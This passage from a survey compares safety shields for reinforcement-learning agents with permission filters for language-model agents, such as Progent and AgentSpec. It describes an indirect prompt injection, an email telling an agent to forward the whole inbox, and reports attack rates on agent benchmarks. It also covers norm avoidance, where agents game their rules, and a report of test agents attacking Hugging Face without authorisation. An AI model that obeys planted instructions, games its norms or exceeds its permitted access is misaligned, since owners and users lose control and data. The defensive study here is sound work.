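One experiment concerns a scheme for spreading out households' use of electricity. When demand is high, users are supposed to wait for a random time, but a selfish user can gain by ignoring the delay. When the rule had to keep the probability of such cheating to at most 0.1, the lowest penalty for blocking actions was 52. With a limit of 0.01, which is ten times as strict, the lowest penalty was 186, about three and a half times as high.

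In another experiment, an investor had to keep at least 90 per cent of the highest expected profit. The best rule blocked just one action, so the investor had to buy shares immediately, and any choices after that met the target. But one program took 209 seconds to solve the larger version of this problem, which had 21,593 states, and another found no optimal solution within five minutes. Finding a single good strategy for the same model took about two seconds.

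### Comparing an action with the safest one

A cheaper approach is to judge each action against the best alternative. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give each action a risk value, which is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield then allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action available)

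where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If δ is 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. If it is 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and if it is 0, it allows everything. At least one action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck.

This rule can be too strict. In the two-step example, b and c carry no risk, so any value of δ above 0 blocks both a and d. The agent then uses none of the 0.1 it could have used.

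The rule can also be too lenient. Suppose instead that a and d each fail with probability 0.06, and b and c each fail with probability 0.03. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows all four actions. The safest course, b and then c, has a risk of about 0.059, but a followed by d has a risk of 0.116, which exceeds the limit. The shield guarantees that the safest course remains available, but it does not guarantee that every compliant policy is safe. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability.

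They also describe a more conservative test, which assumes that the agent will make the worst possible choices later and sets a fixed limit on the resulting risk. This is a universal test over continuations. In the original two-step example, it blocks a, whose worst continuation has a risk of 0.126, and so produces the second rule set. But they warn that it may be too restrictive or leave the agent with no allowed action. For instance, if d failed with probability 0.12, the test would block both actions in s₀, even though b followed by c is completely safe.

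They tested the relative shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. To make the calculation manageable, they considered only the next ten steps and left out the dots, which affect the score but not safety. This reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². Even so, computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor.

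The table gives the results over 300 episodes of training.

| Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The mazes also differed in size, so the rows do not isolate the effect of the number of ghosts. The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop them from surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 per cent. Shielding improved performance in these tests partly because a collision or capture carried a large penalty.

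### Keeping account of the risk

The original test failed because it forgot the risk already taken, so a natural solution is to treat the limit as a budget. Suppose the agent may fail with total probability L, and it takes an action that fails immediately with probability p. If it survives, its risk from then on may be at most

(L − p) / (1 − p)

After a, the budget is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, which is too small to allow d. After b, the budget is still 0.1, which is enough. The budget therefore gives the same result as the rule that allows d only after b.

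If an action can lead to several states, the designer has to divide the allowed risk among them. In the two rooms, let x and y be the probabilities with which the agent may take the fatal action. Each room comes up half the time, so the total risk is within the allowed 0.5 if x + y is at most 1. The designer can assign all the risk to one room, split it equally, or divide it any other way. Heck and colleagues show that every division with x + y = 1 gives a safe shield that cannot be enlarged, so this example has infinitely many maximal shields.

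They also propose two shields that avoid dividing the budget, by making an assumption about the branches that the agent did not visit:

- The **optimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices there. At each step it calculates how much riskier the agent's choice is than the safest one, multiplies this by the probability of getting that far, and adds the result to a running total. When the total would exceed the budget, it allows only the safest actions.
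- The **pessimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have made the most dangerous choices there. It allows a risky action only once the agent has made enough safe choices to offset this assumption.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not make every policy safe. In the two-room example, it allows the fatal action in each room, so an agent that always takes it is certain to fail. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it blocks the fatal action in both rooms, even though allowing it in one would be acceptable. In the two-step example, the pessimistic shield blocks *a* and gives the second rule set.

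Heck and colleagues use a log of past choices to build a shield that is safe for every policy and less strict. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. For each choice in the log, a program calculates the risk of the worst policy that the shield would allow if the choice were added, and adds it only if this risk is within the limit. The shield gradually approaches a maximal one, but which one depends on the order of the log. In the two-step example, if the shield ignores history, a log that begins with a leads to the first rule set, and a log that begins with d leads to the second.

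The shield can also grow as the agent works, but only between episodes. If it could change during an episode, it might allow the fatal action in whichever room the agent had reached. Each version of the shield would be safe on its own, but an agent that always took the fatal action would always fail.

They tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that handles requests, and two drone delivery tasks. The table shows results for an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed. The "fixed margin" shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' method that lets an action exceed the lowest available risk by up to a set amount.

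| Task and limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Fixed margin | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Battery, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

The fixed margin had no effect in two of the tasks, where the agent broke the limit as often as without a shield. In the corridor, it was as strict as a rule that allows only the safest actions. It did best in the larger drone task, where it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed that result. The shield built from a log kept the risk almost exactly at the limit in all four tasks.

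Building such a shield takes a lot of data. In most tests it needed about 40,000 steps to become nearly as permissive as it would get. It also learns little from an agent whose behaviour rarely repeats, because each entry in the log applies to only one history. In the smaller drone task, with a limit of 0.2 and an agent that chose at random, the shield allowed 72 per cent of actions, the same as the strictest shield. A version that ignored history allowed 81 per cent and kept the risk to 0.027, because what it learned about an action in a state applied however the agent had reached that state. But for the reward-seeking agent in the same task, ignoring history reduced the share of allowed actions from 66 to 24 per cent.

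## Permissions and action filters for software agents

A shield needs a model of what each action can lead to. Nobody has such a model for a *software agent* like a language-model assistant that reads a person's email, edits files and books flights, so its owner usually relies on a list of rules. The agent acts by issuing *calls*. Each call names a tool, such as "delete file", and gives its arguments, such as the path of the file to delete. A filter between the agent and its tools checks each call against the rules before the call takes effect.

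A rule can name a tool, a command pattern, or an access scope, such as everything inside one folder. Each of these covers many possible calls.

### An "allow" rule covers every call under its label

Suppose a software agent now looks after the server with the full disk. The owner knows that the agent will have to delete temporary files, and so writes the rule "allow: delete file". This justification is existential, since it establishes only that some deletions are safe (⟨delete⟩safe). But the filter passes every deletion, including one that removes the shared folder, so the rule protects the server only if all deletions are safe ([delete]safe).

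A careful human administrator who receives a vague permission may ask what the owner meant, but the filter has no such step. Once the rule is in place, the agent alone chooses which files to delete, and it may be mistaken or may be following instructions that a stranger hid in a file.

The rule is a *label-level* permission because it covers every call with a given label. A *call-level* permission covers one call with all its arguments filled in, such as deleting the backup from March. A call-level permission leaves the agent no choice about how to act, but the outcome still depends on the circumstances, since deleting that backup is harmless only if a second copy exists.

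### A made-up example with 1,000 calls

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls to "delete file", of which 970 are harmless and 30 destroy something that somebody needed. If the owner allows every call with that label because some are harmless, all 30 harmful calls pass. If the owner refuses every call because some are harmful, the filter also blocks the 970 harmless ones.

Now suppose the owner splits the label by file path. Of the 1,000 calls, 900 concern the cache folder and are all harmless. The other 100 concern other folders, and 70 of them are harmless and 30 harmful. The owner can allow the first group and either block the second or have the filter send each call in it to a person to decide. The table assumes that the person always decides correctly.

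| Rule | Harmful calls passed | Harmless calls blocked | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every deletion | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Block every deletion | 0 | 970 | 0 |
| Ask about every deletion | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Allow the cache folder, block the rest | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Allow the cache folder, ask about the rest | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Blocking loses 70 useful deletions, and asking interrupts somebody 100 times. If the person always answers correctly, asking is better as long as the disruption from each question outweighs less than 0.7 of the value of a useful deletion. If the person wrongly approves one harmful call in ten, three harmful calls pass. Blocking is then better if each of those calls does more damage than about 23 useful deletions are worth, even if the questions cause no disruption.

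Splitting the label also raises the share of questions that concern a harmful call from 3 per cent to 30 per cent. This matters because a person who has approved dozens of harmless calls in a row may stop reading closely.

The existential and universal readings originally gave different results for all 1,000 calls, and now they differ on 100. A finer description never increases this number, because the readings differ only on mixed labels, which cover both harmless and harmful calls, and splitting a label that isn't mixed never produces one that is. How much a split helps depends on the argument used to make it. Splitting the deletions by hour of the day, for example, would probably leave most of the groups mixed.

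Here a program applies the philosophers' reply, which is to describe the permitted action more narrowly. It can do this only when something it can read distinguishes harmless calls from harmful ones.

### Blocking whatever no rule allows

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a filter whose rules can mention arguments. (This is Tianneng Shi, not the author of the river example.) Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. A call goes ahead if it meets two requirements:

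1. No "forbid" rule matches it.
2. At least one "allow" rule matches it.

Progent blocks any call that its rules do not mention. This default suits the universal reading, since an owner can leave out any label they have not checked. But it does not enforce that reading, because an owner can still write a broad "allow" rule on the grounds that some of the calls it covers are safe.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, a kind of attack called *indirect prompt injection*. The rules in force at that point allow the agent to read the 20 latest emails and to send Slack messages only to the user. No rule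 allows it to send email, so the attack fails, and the agent still posts the summary.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, an SMT solver, then checks whether each change would allow any call that the current rules do not. If it would not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval, which the owner can leave to a person or to a fixed setting.

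Only changes that allow more calls need approval, because if a general action is universally permitted, so is any more specific version of it. Existential permission does not carry over in this way, so removing calls may eliminate the only safe way to finish the task, and the automatic check would not detect this.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, messaging, travel or office tasks and tool results contain planted instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model, and the filter accepted every proposal to widen the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, but that measure would miss a useful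 call that Progent blocked if the agent finished the task another way.

Shi and colleagues also tested a filter that works at the level of labels. Before the agent starts, a language model picks the tools that the task needs, and the filter removes all the others. This filter let through more attacks than Progent did and reduced the number of completed tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute both results to the fact that the filter doesn't check arguments, so it can only block or allow a tool completely. The invented deletions have the same problem before the split.

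When a person reviewed the first rules and every change that widened them, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 per cent of rule changes widened the rules, so such reviews need not be frequent. On ASB, most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew more about the tools stopped these attacks too.

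*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a policy language that can use the same default, called explicit permission and implicit prohibition. The language also lets a rule-writer attach a duty to a permission. For example, a rule can permit an agent to install software on a company's machine if the agent accepts a duty to notify the head of information security. Rego and Cedar, two existing policy languages, cannot express such a duty.

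In that example, the filter allows the installation, then returns the tool's result to the agent along with the duty to send the notice. Whether the installation ends in a safe state therefore depends on whether the agent sends the notice, just as the outcome of Professor Procrastinate's acceptance depends on what he does afterwards. An owner who wants to be certain would have to require the notice before the installation.

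### Passing whatever no rule catches

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language with the opposite default, in which a call that matches no rule goes ahead. Each rule has a trigger (such as an attempted bank transfer), a condition to check, and a response. The response may be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the language model re-examine its plan, or carry out a prepared action.

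Here "permitted" means "not forbidden", as in Meyer's system. If the owner forgets a rule, AgentSpec's default lets a harmful call pass, while Progent's default blocks a useful one.

Wang and colleagues' rule for bank transfers resembles the last row of the table above. The agent can transfer money to verified family members without asking, but it must ask the user about all other transfers, which include both safe and unsafe ones.

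Wang and colleagues' first test used 750 risky programming instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, go ahead as harmless, including all 24 in the category "unsafe deserialization". The rules had flagged those 24 for a technique that can be dangerous but was harmless in these programs.

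The rules did not flag the other 89 programs. Of these, 58 came from two categories in which inspection showed that the agent had not produced the requested flaw. In the other categories, the rules missed 31 of 364 programs, or about 9 per cent. Because every instruction was risky, the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

One test gave a household robot both hazardous and safe tasks. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories. The highest rate was 79 per cent, in the category for breaking and dropping things. With AgentSpec, it carried out no hazardous instructions, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

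One of the robot's rules stops it from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, such as houseplants. The rule also blocks pouring onto any object the owner forgot to list. An owner can therefore use the cautious default for dangerous labels and the permissive one for everything else.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of risky programs. The published figures for the robot are hard to interpret because the abstract and a results table differ. In the abstract, 95.56 per cent is the rules' precision, meaning the share of flagged cases that were truly risky, and 70.96 per cent is the share of risky cases they caught. In the table, 95.56 per cent is the share of risky cases caught. The rules missed 29 per cent of risky cases by the abstract's figures, but only about 4 per cent by the table's.

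### Supervisors that reason with norms

Some filters use a deontic logic to determine which actions are allowed. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues) uses defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions and stronger rules can override weaker ones. At each step, a theorem prover works out which of the agent's possible actions the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those actions, and the trained agent picks the best remaining one.

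They tested it on the game PAC-MAN. After the player eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and the player can eat them for extra points. A "vegan" norm forbids eating the ghosts.

The logic defines permission existentially, as Meyer's does. But under a separate set of rules, any move that *could* result in eating a ghost counts as eating one. If a scared ghost might enter the cell to the north, moving north counts as eating it, and the supervisor removes the move. Because these rules describe actions cautiously, the filter applies a universal test despite the existential definition of permission. It passes a move only if no outcome covered by the rules breaks the norm.

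When every available move counts as a violation, the supervisor scores each move by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and offers the agent the highest-scoring moves.

In a first test of 100 games, the supervised player ate no ghosts at all. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, later ran 1,000 games under each of several sets of norms:

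| Norms | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1.74 |
| Do not eat ghosts | 90.7% | 0.04 |
| Also, do not enter a cell with a power pellet | 13.9% | 0 |
| Also, do not enter the area around a power pellet | 0% | 0 |

The vegan norm almost eliminated ghost-eating, with 43 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games, and had little effect on the number of wins. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the player is forced to violate the norm in only two kinds of situation, both with ghosts blocking every way out. A shield would steer the player away from these traps, but the supervisor does not, because it considers only one move at a time.

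The last two rows show that forbidding a mixed action can make winning harder or impossible. Entering a pellet's cell harms no ghost, but it lets the player eat ghosts. Forbidding entry to that cell prevented every violation, but also most of the wins. Forbidding the whole area put some of the ordinary food out of reach, so the player could not win.

Part of the loss arose because the agent had trained without the supervisor, so its policy did not account for moves the supervisor would remove. When the supervisor removed its preferred move, the agent sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it. Blocking an action can therefore lose much more than the value of that action. Progent reduces this problem by sending the agent the reason for a blocked call and a suggestion to try another tool or other arguments.

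Neufeld and colleagues also tried an explicit permission as an exception to the vegan norm. Once the player had broken the norm, it could eat any ghost for the rest of the game. In 1,000 games, the player now broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. They attribute the increase to the agent learning from the points for the extra ghosts, which led it into more situations where eating one was unavoidable.

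Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls it *norm avoidance* when an agent learns to game its norms in ways the designer did not intend, and proposes a way to mitigate this. In his system, advisers representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current context, and their verdict guides the agent's learning.

Other successors also apply the norms during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor while the agent learns. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds a technique that counts violations. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) trains the agent to minimise its penalties for breaking norms, including norms with exceptions and duties that arise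 only after a violation.

Training of this kind can stop an agent from repeatedly choosing blocked actions. But an owner who cannot tolerate a single violation still needs the filter after training, as with shields.

### Effects that the call does not reveal

If the 100 invented deletions outside the cache folder all concern old backups, the call to delete a backup looks the same whether or not a second copy exists. Splitting the calls further by their arguments therefore won't separate the 70 harmless ones from the 30 harmful ones. The filter would have to check for a second copy. If it can't, the owner has to block the group, ask somebody who knows, or accept the harm.

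A fact that the check relies on may also change afterward. In one version of the PAC-MAN test, only eating the blue ghost was forbidden. The supervised player sometimes entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment as that ghost. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not scared, so the move did not count as eating it. The pellet then took effect as they met, and the player ate the ghost without breaking any norm as written.

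### Harmless calls that add up

In an earlier example, the owner let the administrator delete any one of three backups but not all three. A filter that examines each call separately will allow all three deletions. Kekatos et al. (2026) observe in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that obligations that depend on location, history and content together are "rarely broken by any one action".

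One solution is to check each call against the calls before it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses rules that flag a sensitive call unless an approval came earlier in the sequence. A call to a tool whose name begins with "get", "read" or "search" does not count as approval, because reading something does not grant permission. Another rule treats an outside email address as a known contact only if it appeared in a suitable field of an earlier result.

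These rules still depend on labels. The program classifies a tool by looking for certain strings in its name, so the rules don't catch a harmful tool with an unexpected name, and the study counts such cases as misses. The basic rule also requires only some earlier approval, so approving one deletion may permit all later ones. The permission then applies to the label again rather than to the individual call.

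*TraceGrant* (2026) keeps a record of the task as it proceeds. It ties each proposed effect to a still-open duty, to evidence for the arguments that carry authority, and to the remaining budget. With a budget of one deletion, such a filter could allow the first backup deletion and block the second, although the two calls are equally harmless on their own.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim in terms of the two quantifiers. *Capability* is existential because it requires only that some course of action reach the goal. *Reliability* is universal because every step the agent actually takes must satisfy the rules. This is close to van der Meyden's requirement that every step on a route be green. The filter has to check each step the agent takes, but not every route it might take.

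When one agent delegates work to another, their system gives the second agent only the permissions that both would have, so delegation cannot widen them. In their evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8 per cent of the events that violated policy, and the agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. The chance of missing a violation is higher in long tasks, which can contain more of them. If a run contained ten violating events and the system had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of missing each one, it would miss at least one about 41 per cent of the time.

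### Tasks authorised only by their goal

A user who asks an agent to "make the tests pass" or "find me a good laptop" authorises a result without specifying how to achieve it. The user probably assumes that some acceptable way exists, but may not know which calls it would require. The request is an existential permission, so a filter cannot check individual calls against it.

Progent derives call-level rules from the goal and controls how they widen, but the rules can only be as precise as the goal allows. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the calls a task needs, such as a web page that tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product to other valid choices. The user's request could justify every call in such an attack.

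An agent may also find a way that the person who set the task never considered. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. When an instruction specifies only a result, limits on how the agent achieves it have to come from restricting the tools, accounts and network connections it can access.
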